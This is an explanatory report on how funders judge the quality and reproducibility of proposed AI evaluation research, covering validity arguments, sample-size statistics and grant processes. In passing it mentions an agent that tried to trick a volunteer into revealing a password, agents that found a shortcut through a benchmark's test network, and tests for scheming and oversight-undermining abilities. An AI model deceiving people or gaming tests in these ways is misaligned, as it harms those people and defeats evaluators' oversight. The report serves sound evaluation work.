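# How funders judge the quality and reproducibility of AI evaluation research before they pay for it

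## What a funder has to judge, and why it is hard to judge in advance

An AI evaluation is the process of measuring what an AI system does, including the tasks, test conditions, scoring and reporting of results. Foundations, governments and AI companies pay researchers to develop evaluations because other decisions depend on them. Some AI developers, for instance, have promised to pause training or tighten security if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of ability. Open Philanthropy, an American philanthropic funder, worried in its 2025 *Request for Proposals* for better tests of AI capabilities that evaluation was not yet mature enough to support such decisions. It also reported that the British and American government testing institutes had already used two benchmarks from its previous call, LAB-Bench for biology and Cybench for hacking, to examine models from Anthropic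 and OpenAI before release. A poor grant decision can therefore affect a judgement, a year or two later, about whether a model is safe.

### The parts of an evaluation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. It is only part of an evaluation, though people often call the whole evaluation a benchmark. To test whether an AI agent (a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line) can repair software, researchers use broken programs as the tasks. The model runs in a harness, or scaffold, which is the software that gives it tools, prompts and memory and carries out the actions it selects. Elicitation is the testers' effort to get the model's best performance, for example by rewriting the prompts or by fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples. Scoring turns the agent's work into a number,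 using automatic checks or human or AI graders. The report then has to state the conditions that produced the number.

Any of these parts can change the score. One study that Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy's name since November 2025) lists as earlier work in the same call found that fine-tuning GPT-4 raised its score by 26 percentage points, while improving the harness around the model made no statistically significant difference. By contrast, a preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o1-preview by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, found that changing the harness improved performance significantly. No one could have predicted either result from a description of the tasks.

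How results are reported matters just as much. If an agent solves a typical task on 20% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, it will solve that task at least once in ten attempts about 89% of the time. A tester could truthfully publish either figure, and readers learn very little from it unless they know which one it is.

Under that 2025 call, researchers could apply for money to build benchmarks, study evaluation methods, or build infrastructure for outside testers. A study of methods might ask how far extra elicitation raises scores, or whether a cheap test can predict the result of an expensive one. Infrastructure could include secure ways to examine a company's model without taking possession of it, or additions to Inspect, the British institute's open-source software for running evaluations. A funder can run a finished benchmark and see what happens. A study of methods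 produces a claim that the funder still has to verify, and infrastructure is useful only if testers adopt it. This report mostly covers benchmarks, where funders have published the most about what they want.

### What quality means

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. The term comes from psychological testing, and Open Philanthropy illustrated it in a 2023 call for benchmarks of AI agents with the interview question "How satisfied are you with your life?" An unhappy person might give a cheerful answer because it is socially acceptable, and the test would then overstate their well-being. A test is also less valid if it gives a low score to someone who is doing well. AI benchmarks can make both errors. A programming test might reward a model for remembering solutions it saw in training, or fail a capable model because the instructions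 left out a necessary file.

Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts behaviour outside the test. A software benchmark has some predictive validity if agents that score higher on it also complete more of the repair jobs a company gives them in the following months. Nobody can establish this by inspecting the tasks, because the evidence comes later and from outside the benchmark.

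Statistical precision describes how much a score could vary by chance. For a system that solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), provided the tasks are roughly a random sample of the work the tester cares about. About 95 times in 100, the true rate lies within two standard errors of the score. For a system that solves half its tasks, that margin is about 3 percentage points either way with 1,000 tasks and about 30 points with ten.

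Funders differ on how much precision they will give up for realism. In *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations*, a 2024 offer to pay outside organisations for tests, Anthropic preferred 1,000 or 10,000 questions to 100, other things being equal, but also saw value in small, high-quality sets. In 2023, Open Philanthropy was willing to pay for benchmarks of ten or twenty tasks, because difficult tasks with real consequences are hard to write and run in large numbers.

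This report distinguishes reproducibility from replication, though many writers treat them as synonyms. Reproducibility means getting the same result again from the same model, tasks, code and settings. Replication means that an independent team reaches a consistent result with its own run or its own data. Suppose a group reports that an agent solved 18 of 40 tasks. A colleague who runs the group's files with the same model and also gets 18 has reproduced the result. A second laboratory that writes 40 new tasks of the same kind and finds that the agent solves a similar share has replicated it.

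A result can be reproducible and still be wrong. If the scoring script has a bug that gives credit for an empty file, it will give the same wrong credit on every run. Exact reproduction may also be more than a funder should demand. The 2023 call allowed for benchmarks in which the same agent gets different outcomes on different runs, for instance because the task involves dealing with people. For such a benchmark, it makes more sense to reproduce the range of scores over many runs.

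### Who pays

Philanthropies are the most visible funders. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), gives away mainly the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It granted $25 million through its 2023 call and offered between $200,000 and $5 million per grant in 2025, according to its own announcement. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, invited proposals in 2026 for up to $1 million in one tier and from $1 million to $5 million or more in another. Among governments, Britain stands out for its AI Security Institute, a directorate of the science and technology ministry that does its own research and also runs a grants programme. An opinion piece, Mint's *AI oversight* (2026), put the institute's annual budget at about £66 million, against $10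 million for its American counterpart. The British government has since promised it a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (2026). AI companies also pay, either directly, as Anthropic does, or through the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support together with several philanthropies. In one round, that fund chose 11 projects from more than 100 proposals, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Some support comes in kind. Snorkel AI's *Open Benchmarks Grants*, which the data company expanded to $30 million in October 2026, provides expert labelling, engineering help and computing power.

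A funder may doubt an evaluator's independence when the companies under test pay for its work. The California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan pointed out, in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), that independent evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they examine. METR takes no funding from AI companies, though it uses free tokens, the units in which those companies sell access to their models. Philanthropic funding has critics too. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objected that many evaluation groups share board members, former employers and donors from the effective altruism movement, whose members try to direct charity to where it does the most good. Shared donors don't make any particular result wrong, but they give a funder reason to ask who else pays an applicant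 and to choose at least some reviewers from outside that circle.

### The stages of a grant

Most grants for evaluation work follow a similar sequence. The times below come from the 2025 call and from Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, which describes the funder's usual practice. The last column shows what a funder can learn about quality at each stage.

| Stage | What happens | What the funder can check |
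|---|---|---|
| Call | The funder publishes what it will pay for and how it will choose | Nothing yet |
| Short application | The applicant spends about an hour on a form; the funder aims to reply within three weeks | Whether the idea fits the call |
| Full proposal | The applicant spends two to six hours; another reply within about three weeks | The plan on paper |
| Investigation | One to three months of questions, or four to six for complex grants | The plan under questioning, the team, any sample tasks |
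| Award | Senior staff decide, often within one or two weeks; a partner body then makes legal checks | The whole case, for the last time before payment |
| Payment | The median wait in 2024 was 22 days for an American nonprofit and 76 for a university outside the United States | Nothing new |
| Follow-up | A call or a form, commonly every six months | Progress and, at the end, the evaluation itself |

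Coefficient Giving effectively decides on a grant when senior staff conditionally approve it, which is earlier than the table might suggest. Over 99.5% of conditionally approved grants are then funded, and most of the rest are cancelled or postponed at the grantee's request. The remaining steps are administrative and legal. By default the funder requires no formal written report, but a grantee who wants a renewal goes through a new investigation that looks at progress. The most informative check is to run the finished tasks on real systems, which is possible only after the funder has spent the money.

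Schmidt Sciences set a single deadline in May 2026 and had its own staff and external reviewers judge the proposals. Anthropic reviews submissions as they arrive. It gives the developers it selects access to its specialists while they build, because in its experience an evaluation usually takes several rounds of revision. This access helps the evaluation, but it also gives Anthropic some influence over how it is tested.

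### Forty software tasks

As a hypothetical example, a small university team asks for $400,000 over 18 months to build 40 long software tasks for AI agents. In each task, the agent would get a copy of a large program and a job that takes an experienced engineer several days, such as replacing an outdated component without breaking anything else. Automatic checks would score the result. The team would run several current models on the tasks and publish the scores.

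The funder can work out the price and the precision right away. Each task costs $10,000, and the precision will be modest. If an agent solves 20 of the 40 tasks, the margin of error is about 15 points either way, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 65%. Running the same tasks more times would average out the variation between runs, but not the variation that comes from having written these 40 tasks rather than another 40.

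A funder also has to judge whether the tasks will be sound, which is hard because they do not exist yet. The team may write instructions that can reasonably be read in two ways, or checks that reject a correct solution or accept a trick. Good intentions and a careful plan offer limited protection. Anthropic advises developers to write one to five tasks first, run a model on them and read the record of what it did, because they will frequently find that the test misses its target or is too easy. It adds that when models have scored highly on safety tests, the experts have mostly concluded that a high score on that version was not enough to worry them. This is one company's recollection, without figures, but it comes from people who build evaluations for a living and had good reason to get them right the first time.

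The funder also cannot tell whether the tasks will still be useful when the grant ends. A test is saturated when systems score so high on it that it no longer separates them. When FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult unpublished mathematics problems, first appeared, the leading models solved less than 2% of it. Open Philanthropy reported that OpenAI's o3 had solved 25% by early 2025. OpenAI ran that test itself, with much more computing power and prior access to the benchmark, so the test conditions may explain part of the jump. In 2023, Open Philanthropy had already observed that scores on several benchmarks had quickly risen from below 10% to above 50%, and admitted that it did not know how to prevent this. A proposal is written for the models available when the team applies, and models can change a lot in eighteen months.

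A funder also has to judge whether anyone else will be able to rerun the work. Long tasks are expensive. Open Philanthropy was prepared to accept individual tasks that cost hundreds or thousands of dollars to run, and at $1,000 each, five runs of all 40 tasks would cost $200,000, half the original grant. The company behind a model may also withdraw or change it. And if the team keeps some tasks private to prevent contamination (tasks leaking into training data and inflating later scores), outsiders cannot check those tasks without the team's help.

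Coefficient Giving has said that when a grant's ultimate goal is hard to measure, it finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis less useful and relies more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking. For the 40 tasks, that means a person has to decide on incomplete evidence.

Funders have four main ways to do this. They can judge the design, looking for reasons to believe the tasks will measure what the team says they will. They can judge the team, assuming that people whose earlier evaluations held up will probably build another that does. They can ask for a preregistered protocol, a time-stamped record of the hypotheses, methods and planned analysis that the team makes before seeing any results. Or they can pay in stages, releasing each part of the $400,000 only when the work so far meets a standard that both sides agreed on in writing.

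## Judging the design of the proposed evaluation

To judge a design, a funder asks the applicant for a validity argument, the reasoning that leads from a score on the proposed tasks to a conclusion about what the system can do elsewhere. For the 40 software tasks, the argument might rest on four claims. Engineers at real companies do this kind of work. The agent gets the files and tools an engineer would have. The automatic checks accept every correct repair and reject all others. The 40 programs resemble other programs closely enough that an agent that repairs half of them would repair about half of the others. If any of these claims is false, the score doesn't support the conclusion the team plans to draw from it.

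The best reason to choose grants on this argument is that collecting more data later cannot close a gap in it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a company laboratory, gives a short proof for safety tests. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers only to requests split across several messages. If the test contains almost no such requests, and attackers send almost nothing else, the model can pass a test of any length and still give a dangerous answer to nearly every attacker. More questions of the same kind would make the score more precise but no more relevant. The same is true of tests of ability. A team could write 4,000 short programming puzzles, measure a model's success rate to within about 1.5 percentage points, and still not know whether the model can do a week of engineering.

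A design is also easier to fix before the grant, when a team can replace a bad task idea in an afternoon. After 18 months, the funder has spent $400,000 and the team has little incentive to admit that its test is flawed. Judging the design also gives newcomers a chance. In its *RFP* (2024) for research on AI agents, the AI Safety Fund accepted applicants with no record in the field if their project looked promising and had a clear scope.

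The academic case rests on an analogy with psychological and educational testing. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that benchmark scores can support a wide range of scientific conclusions, provided that researchers explicitly consider construct validity. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) breaks validity into separate questions. If someone concludes that a model can reason because it solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems, one question is whether the problems cover enough of what people mean by reasoning. Another is whether scores on them rise and fall with other accepted measures, such as tests of common sense. A reviewer can answer the first question from a plan, but the second needs data, which at this stage an applicant has only from a pilot.

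### The five conditions in the 2025 call

Every new benchmark in Coefficient Giving's 2025 call had to meet five conditions.

The first was relevance to global catastrophic risk, meaning enormous harm, such as a threat to billions of lives. The tasks had to measure an ability that plays a direct part in a plausible route to such harm. The funder was most interested in automated AI research, rapid mastery of unfamiliar and hostile environments, cyberattack, and abilities that help a system undermine human oversight, such as scheming or persuasion. It included AI research because systems that do it well could speed up AI progress faster than society can adapt. It also expected that AI systems would probably become good at AI research before other kinds of research, because machine learning gives quick feedback, requires little physical work and has plenty of training data. Applicants who wanted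 to test something else had to supply a specific threat model (a step-by-step account of how the harm would come about) and show that the ability was necessary to it.

Coefficient Giving also preferred tests of a dangerous ability to tests of its precursors. It valued tests of cyberattack skill above tests of general programming skill, and tests of the steps of an attack that hold attackers back above both. By that standard the 40 software tasks look weak, because replacing an outdated component in a large program is at best a precursor of anything catastrophic. The team could improve its chances by choosing programs that AI researchers use to train models, and tasks that slow those researchers down.

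The second condition limited the call to evaluations of agents. The system under test had to break a complex task into parts, pursue a goal over many steps and cope with new situations without human guidance. This excluded question-and-answer benchmarks, however difficult.

The funder's third criterion was construct validity, which it applied to low scores as well as high ones. It acknowledged that this is often difficult to assess and gave signs that a reviewer can look for. Tasks should be bottlenecks in the threat model, resemble what human professionals do, and where possible give the model the environment and tools those professionals use. Applicants could propose alternatives if they justified them. The funder accepted smaller subtasks as a way to tell weak systems apart, but a high score had to require the model to work out which subtasks were necessary and link them together unaided.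 For instance, if the software team gave the agent a list of the files to change, the team would be doing part of the job it meant to test.

The fourth condition was that the tasks be difficult, probably enough to challenge world-class experts and take them days or more, so that a good score would be unambiguous evidence of serious risk. A model that fails an easy test is unlikely to have the dangerous capability, so easy tests can rule out a risk. But a model that passes one may or may not be dangerous, and Coefficient Giving wanted tests that could also show that a serious risk exists.

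The last condition was good scientific practice. A team should keep a representative set of tasks private and measure how much better models do on the public ones, since a large gap would suggest contamination. It should also document the base model, the scaffold, the prompts and any other improvement made after training. In *Evals projects I'd like to see*, a personal post advertising the call, a member of the funder's staff also wanted standards for reporting the effort spent on prompts, the computing power, the time limit, the tools, and whether the score counts a single success among several attempts. The post described current evaluation as more like "model whispering" than science. Of the five conditions, this is the easiest to check on paper, because a reviewer can see whether the plan reserves tasks and money for a private set.

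The funder counted four further features as a bonus: tasks that run in widely used software, ideally Inspect; scoring in fine steps instead of pass or fail; feedback the agent can act on, for example from an automatic grader; and comparison scores from people, often both professionals and novices, with adequate tools, time, training and incentives. Human scores are expensive, which may be why they were optional. If each of the 40 software tasks takes an engineer four days, one attempt at each would take 160 days of skilled work.

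### What changed after 2023

Open Philanthropy's earlier call, from November 2023, had a broader aim. Experts disagreed about whether language models would soon transform the economy or stall, and the funder wanted tests that could change minds on both sides. Sceptics should become more open to the idea of extreme abilities if agents scored well, and worried experts should relax a little if agents scored badly. The funder summed up its priorities as "three Cs": construct validity, consequential tasks and a continuous scale.

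The funder's slides for applicants, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, set an ambitious standard for construct validity: everyone should agree that a high score implies a real-world capability. The funder favoured tasks from real professions and held games and other artificial settings to a higher bar, because nobody can say what a given level of chess skill implies about the economy. As an example of a consequential task, it cited AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman's proposal to ask a system to make a million dollars.

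A continuous scale means that scores should rise gradually as systems improve. The funder suggested that a team could include tasks ranging from simple to very hard, choose jobs with no natural ceiling, such as making a small model perform better, or give partial credit. In a 2023 study by Kinniment and colleagues, an agent trying to trick a volunteer into giving up a password researched its target, wrote a reasonable email and built an unconvincing web page. The study graded results as complete, partially complete or incomplete. The funder suggested that experts could instead rate from 0 to 100 how close the agent came, or that testers could count how often a person had to help.

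| | 2023 call | 2025 call |
|---|---|---|
| What scores should reveal | Agents' effect on the real world in the near future | Abilities that could contribute to a global catastrophe |
| Hardest tasks | A few hours or more for a typical expert | Probably days or more for world-class experts |
| Gradual scoring | One of three top priorities | A bonus |
| Private test set, documented conditions | Not among the stated priorities | Required |
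| Cheapness, objective scoring, many tasks | Desirable, but acceptable to sacrifice | No separate condition |
| Work other than benchmarks | A companion call | Part of the same call |

Two of these changes conflict. Harder tasks make a test last longer, but if every current system scores zero, the test provides no useful information until some model suddenly does well. A continuous scale would reduce that problem, yet the funder demoted it to a bonus. The funder did not explain why, but the 2025 call listed the best way to build continuous measures for long, complex tasks as an open research question, so it may have been reluctant to require them.

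The results of the first call may explain the stricter conditions on difficulty and relevance. LAB-Bench and Cybench succeeded by one measure, since government testers used them on new models. But in its 2025 call, fifteen months after the first, Coefficient Giving noted that an Anthropic model had already matched or beaten human experts in two of LAB-Bench's five categories. It also described Cybench as a test of a precursor skill, because the tasks do not directly measure whether a model can find the previously unknown security flaws that elite attackers exploit.

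### Schmidt Sciences and the other calls

Schmidt Sciences judges proposals as a whole against six considerations. It asks whether the project fits its research agenda, whether the science is sound and likely to yield general insight, how much the project would advance the field and reduce risk, whether the scope suits the budget and duration, whether the team has the skills and time, and whether the cost is reasonable. Construct validity appears instead in a separate list of common reasons why proposals are not competitive, which includes offering evaluations "without a credible validity argument".

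Schmidt Sciences gave three examples of what a validity argument might cover: construct validity, predictive validity and robustness under optimization pressure. Its research agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, describes the third as whether a test remains informative when people teach to it. Coefficient Giving's conditions address this only through private test sets, which protect against leaked tasks but do less against a company that trains its model on thousands of close imitations. The agent's score on the private software tasks would then rise without any leak, but it might be no better at the repair jobs that the imitations left out. Schmidt Sciences also asks what would falsify the claim that an evaluation is reliable enough for decisions about releasing a model. A reviewer can ask any applicant the same question, and one who cannot answer it probably has no validity argument.

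Other common failings on the foundation's list are lacking a core focus, describing methods vaguely ("we will explore"), and not saying what anyone would learn if the project failed. The foundation used nearly the same criteria for *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's joint call on groups of interacting AI agents. The call's other backers include Google DeepMind and the British research agency ARIA. Its criteria also included whether commercial interests would solve the problem anyway.

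Only one of the other funders names construct validity as a selection criterion. *Safety Research Grants*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, lists relevance, feasibility, construct validity for proposals about evaluation, and how easily others can implement and reproduce the work. The awards are small, up to $50,000 in credits for the company's model-training service, according to *Announcing Safety Research Grants*. Applicants must send at least a one-page summary, and the company promises to review proposals within a week of the deadline. A one-page summary has room to claim that a metric captures an ability and perhaps to give one or two reasons.

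The AI Safety Fund, which capped its 2024 agent grants at $500,000 and one year, published eight criteria: impact, feasibility, relevance to frontier models, peer review, technical qualifications, ethics, equity, and accessibility. None mentions construct validity. The closest is peer review, which required applicants to explain how they would use feedback from other researchers and how the wider scientific community would validate their findings, but that check comes after the fund has paid.

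Anthropic gave developers ten principles in 2024, several of which overlap with Coefficient Giving's conditions: difficulty at the level of human experts, tasks absent from the training data, expert scores for comparison, and documentation of how the team built the test and where it might mislead. It asked subject specialists to write or review the tasks. It also said that a high score on a safety test should lead experts to believe the model could cause a major incident. For chemical and biological weapons, it told applicants to consider whether they were testing the steps that hold a weapon-maker back. A model may know textbook chemistry perfectly without being able to help anyone with those steps.

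The British government's offer is less specific about evaluations. The AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* gives £50,000 to £200,000 per project for work on safe AI, which can include evaluations, with a particular interest in the institute's own research priorities. For its separate Alignment Project, the institute screens applications for eligibility and then applies five criteria, the first of which is relevance to the project's objectives.

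### What a funder can compute from a proposal

A reviewer can assess a validity argument only by judgement, but can calculate how the number of tasks affects the precision of the results. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many tasks. For an agent that solves half its tasks, going from 40 tasks to 400 cuts the standard error from 7.9 percentage points to 2.5, and the margin of error from 15 points to about 5. At the team's price of $10,000 a task, 400 tasks would cost $4 million.

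The funder may care more about comparisons between models. Suppose an old model solves 20 of the 40 tasks and a new one solves 28. If the models attempted separate sets of tasks, the 20-point difference would have a margin of error of about 21 points, so chance could explain it. If they attempted the same tasks, the useful evidence comes from the tasks where their results differ. If the new model solves everything the old one did and eight more, chance alone would produce eight differences all in one direction about once in 128 times. If it instead gains 13 tasks and loses five, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. A plan to compare models task by task is more useful than a plan to compare two averages, and it costs no more to run.

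All of this assumes that the tasks are independent, meaning that once the overall success rate is known, the result on one task doesn't help predict the result on another. Teams often break that assumption to save money. If the software team takes its 40 tasks from eight programs, five from each, an agent that cannot get a program to start will fail all five tasks from that program. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of tasks by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of tasks in a group and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. With a correlation of 0.3, the 40 tasks provide about as much information as 18 independent ones, and the margin grows from 15 points to about 23. The correction is approximate, but a funder can act on it before paying by asking for more programs and fewer tasks from each.

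Repeated runs cause a similar confusion. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 test prompts. Anthropic scored five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted prompts rather than responses. Kaur calculates that the true share of such prompts lies between 0.33% and 3.09%. What Anthropic published isn't enough to calculate the share of such responses, which matters more to people who use the model. An applicant can avoid the problem at no cost by stating in advance what the team will count.

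Models often score zero on hard benchmarks at first, and that score has a margin of error too. An agent that fails all 40 software tasks could still have a true success rate of up to about 7% on tasks of that kind. For safety tests, where testers hope for zero, Kaur works out how much a result with no harmful answers should change their beliefs about a model. The calculation compares a model that gives harmful answers at some rate *p* with a model that does so half as often. A run of *n* independent prompts with no harmful answers multiplies the odds that the model is the worse of the two by ((1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2))ⁿ. With 520 prompts, those odds fall nearly fourteenfold if *p* is one in 100, but by less than a quarter if *p* is one in 1,000.

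| What the tester wants from a clean run | Prompts needed if the harm rate is 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the model is the worse one | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Less than a 5% chance that the worse model looks clean | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is enough for common harms but far too few for rare ones. Comparing two models takes even more prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a 1% harm rate, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model. The underlying mathematics dates from 1983. The harm rates are assumptions, because companies have published few estimates, but a funder can still use the table to reject a proposal that promises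 to rule out a one-in-10,000 failure with 500 questions.

The same framework can justify small tests. In an example with invented rates, Kaur imagines a skilled attacker's campaign that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then carries as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of one in 1,000. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains. If it also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, its failure is very weak evidence of safety. To estimate the success rate against dangerous models, a team needs a positive control, a model already known to have the dangerous ability, which it can budget for from the start. For the software tasks, experienced engineers could serve much the same purpose. If they fail half the tasks, the team should suspect the instructions before it draws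 conclusions about any model.

### Objections and the funders' replies

At the proposal stage, the case for construct validity is only an argument, because nobody has measured anything yet. Reviewers can find the argument convincing and be wrong, as Anthropic's specialists often were about tests that they later decided were not worrying. Coefficient Giving came close to admitting this problem in 2025, when its open research questions included how anyone can be confident that high scores on tests of dangerous abilities justify action, which is the claim made in a validity argument.

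Funders ask for signs of validity that they can check, such as tasks taken from a real profession, and question applicants during the grant investigation. Reviewing a design can expose a bad test, since a reviewer needs no data to see that a test of textbook knowledge leaves out the hard part of building a weapon. It is much less reliable for confirming a good one, because the remaining mistakes are those that neither the team nor the reviewers have thought of. Some of these become apparent as soon as a model attempts a task, so Anthropic's advice to write between one and five tasks first is very useful to a funder. The software team could build three tasks for about $30,000 at its own price and attach the records of what the agents did.

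Applicants can also write to the criteria. The call shows which words the funder hopes to see, and a language model can supply them, so fluent prose about construct validity is now a poor sign that the applicant understands it. Schmidt Sciences' *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* allows applicants to draft with AI, though the lead researchers remain responsible for accuracy, and rules out letters of support. Schmidt Sciences responds to the problem by requiring concrete experiments, analyses and baselines, along with a statement of what researchers would learn if the project failed.

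How much this objection matters depends on what applicants must do to satisfy a criterion. If a team adds a private test set, a second group of programs and paid human testers only because the funder likes them, the funder still gets all three. But an applicant can claim relevance to catastrophic risk for almost any project by writing a more alarming introduction. Coefficient Giving's request for a threat model from projects outside its listed areas partly solves this problem, because an expert can at least challenge the model step by step.

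Finally, a hard test may not stay hard. Scores jumped on GPQA Diamond, a set of unpublished doctoral-level science questions, as they did early on for FrontierMath. Experts with doctorates scored 69.7%, and the best model had reached 56% before OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7%.

The funders have two replies. One is to ask for tasks well beyond the ability of current models, ones that take experts days, and to accept that the test will have few of them. Forty tasks are too few to distinguish a model that solves 50% from one that solves 55%, but they are easily enough to detect a jump from 10% to 50%. Open Philanthropy had already seen jumps of that kind on several benchmarks by 2023.

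The other reply is that saturation does no harm if the test is consequential enough. Once a model reliably completes tasks that would give it a dangerous ability, the funder has its answer, and it no longer matters that the test cannot rank later models. This argument holds only if experts still accept the tasks as evidence of danger after a model has passed them, and in Anthropic's experience they usually did not.

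## Judging the team and its track record

Models can change faster than a team can build the test it proposed. The biology benchmark LAB-Bench came out in July 2024. Its developers used multiple-choice questions to make grading easier, pasted DNA sequences into the prompts to suit the models of the time, and showed models a single figure without the paper around it. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) call these choices concessions in *LABBench2*, which replaces the benchmark because models had nearly saturated parts of it in under two years. A reviewer in 2024 would have had little reason to object to these choices. The strongest argument for funding based on the team is that the plan will probably be out of date before the grant ends, so the funder needs people who will notice and change it.

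Many important decisions are also too small to appear in a proposal. The American and British governments' AI safety institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in October 2024, and published a joint report the following month (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The British staff found severe errors only after they ran their full set of hacking tasks. One of the agent's tools was timing out, and the prompt left out the name of the machine to attack. In some runs the agent found the answer but submitted it in the wrong format because the instructions were ambiguous, so the staff picked out those submissions by hand and counted them as correct. No reviewer could have found these faults in a plan, and a less careful team would have published scores that were too low.

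Open Philanthropy argued more generally for choosing people over plans in *Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant* (Levine, 2019). Levine wrote that grantees tend to know their work much better than the funder does, so it is usually better to find people who share the funder's main goals and let them work out the details. Many of Open Philanthropy's favourite grants gave money without conditions to an excellent person who was already doing something the field needed. Levine was writing about all the funder's causes, including farm animal welfare and policy advocacy, and gave examples but no figures. The 2025 call for benchmarks was much more prescriptive. Open Philanthropy chose the abilities to test and set five conditions, so in practice it relied on people to carry out a project it had partly designed.

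### The grant investigation

In Coefficient Giving's 2025 call, applicants spent about seven hours at most on the two application forms, and Coefficient Giving planned to give most of them no comments on the first. If both forms succeeded, a staff member called the grant investigator took over, and the applicant could still change the plan and settle the final budget with the investigator. Coefficient Giving estimates that a typical investigation takes about 20 hours of a grantee's time. An older version of the process page, from Open Philanthropy, gave an estimate of two to ten hours.

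The investigator asks about the work itself, the problems the team expects, and what it would do with grants of different sizes. Levine reported that when the funder asked grantees what they would do with twice the money, they usually hadn't thought about it, and that asking often improved the grant. The software team from the earlier example might say that with $800,000 it would write 80 tasks instead of 40, and the investigator would learn very little. If the team said it would first pay engineers to attempt the 40 tasks, to find out whether the instructions make sense, the investigator would learn that it knows where its test is weak.

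Levine also listed questions about the grantee's leadership. Who gains power from this grant, and is the funder happy to bet on them? What are their strengths and weaknesses? Are they short of money? Is the funder asking for something they would not have chosen to do, and if so, why not defer to their judgement? When a well-funded organisation offers an appealing project, Levine advised asking why it can't pay for the project from its existing money. The organisation may have planned to do the work anyway, in which case the grant in effect pays for something else.

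Open Philanthropy sometimes made a grant conditional on particular people staying involved and in control. This matters a great deal for evaluations because one or two people often write most of the harness and the scoring checks. If they leave for an AI company six months into the grant, the university still has the money but no longer has the people the funder meant to support.

The investigator then makes the case for the grant in a document for the senior staff who decide. Levine expected this document to include the best argument that the grant would achieve nothing, and the investigator's reasons for rejecting it. This is useful, but the same person writes both the objection and the reply, after weeks or months of getting to know the applicant. A colleague who has never met the team would probably write a harsher objection.

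Schmidt Sciences relies on reviewers to judge from the proposal whether a team has the expertise, capacity and time for the project's ambitions. In its larger funding tier, it prioritizes projects that are demonstrably a main focus of the lead researcher. A lead researcher's time is easier to verify than their talent, because reviewers can ask for a list of the lead's other grants and the share of the week each one takes. Schmidt Sciences also prefers collaborations between several lead researchers and laboratories. These two preferences may conflict, because a professor who runs one of five collaborating laboratories will find it harder to show that the project is her main work.

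### What a track record can consist of

Funders often look at general credentials. For example, in a call for projects to improve high-stakes decisions, Coefficient Giving listed a background in machine learning, widely used products, and publications or a relevant doctorate. Funders of evaluation work can ask for more directly relevant evidence.

| Evidence | How a funder can check it | How it can mislead |
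|---|---|---|
| Others adopted the team's earlier benchmark | Ask the users what they had to change | People adopt tests that are free and easy to run |
| The team found and corrected its own errors | Compare versions and read the list of changes | A team that never looked for errors has none to report |
| The team released its tasks, code and run records | Rerun a few tasks | A recent release may look tidy because nobody has tried it |
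| The team's forecasts came true | Compare dated forecasts with later scores | A few correct forecasts may be luck |

Corrected errors are probably the most informative evidence in the table, because they show how a team behaves when its own work is wrong. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, describe two errors in CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark that some of them had built. The first involved an attack in which the attacker makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The scoring script gave credit whenever the pause command appeared in the database's log, even if the database had never executed it, which overstated agents' performance by 32.5%. The researchers noticed the second error because agents passed one kind of attack in every trial run, which seemed suspicious. The agents had found a shortcut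 through the test network, and closing it lowered their success rates by 10%.

References can help if the funder chooses them. Applicants tend to suggest people who will praise the team, and Schmidt Sciences does not accept letters of support. Levine said that when Open Philanthropy considered paying for a service to a whole field, it asked organisations in that field whether they would rather have the money themselves. It also asked other funders who might have supported the project what they thought of it. For the software tasks, an investigator could ask a government tester whether it would prefer the finished benchmark or $400,000 to write its own tasks. The investigator could also ask people who used the team's last benchmark how many broken tasks they reported and how long the team took to fix them, since factual questions are harder to answer with mere politeness.

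A forecasting record is the rarest kind of evidence about a team. Coefficient Giving observed in 2025 that evaluators can see what models do now but struggle to predict what they will do later, so a team with a good record would stand out. The record would need to include a fair number of forecasts, because someone who answers ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin will get at least eight right about one time in 18. Open Philanthropy encouraged its investigators to make numerical predictions about each grant, and it tracked these predictions and used them in renewal decisions. It stopped publishing them in its grant write-ups, so outsiders cannot easily check how well its investigators judge teams.

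### LAB-Bench and Cybench

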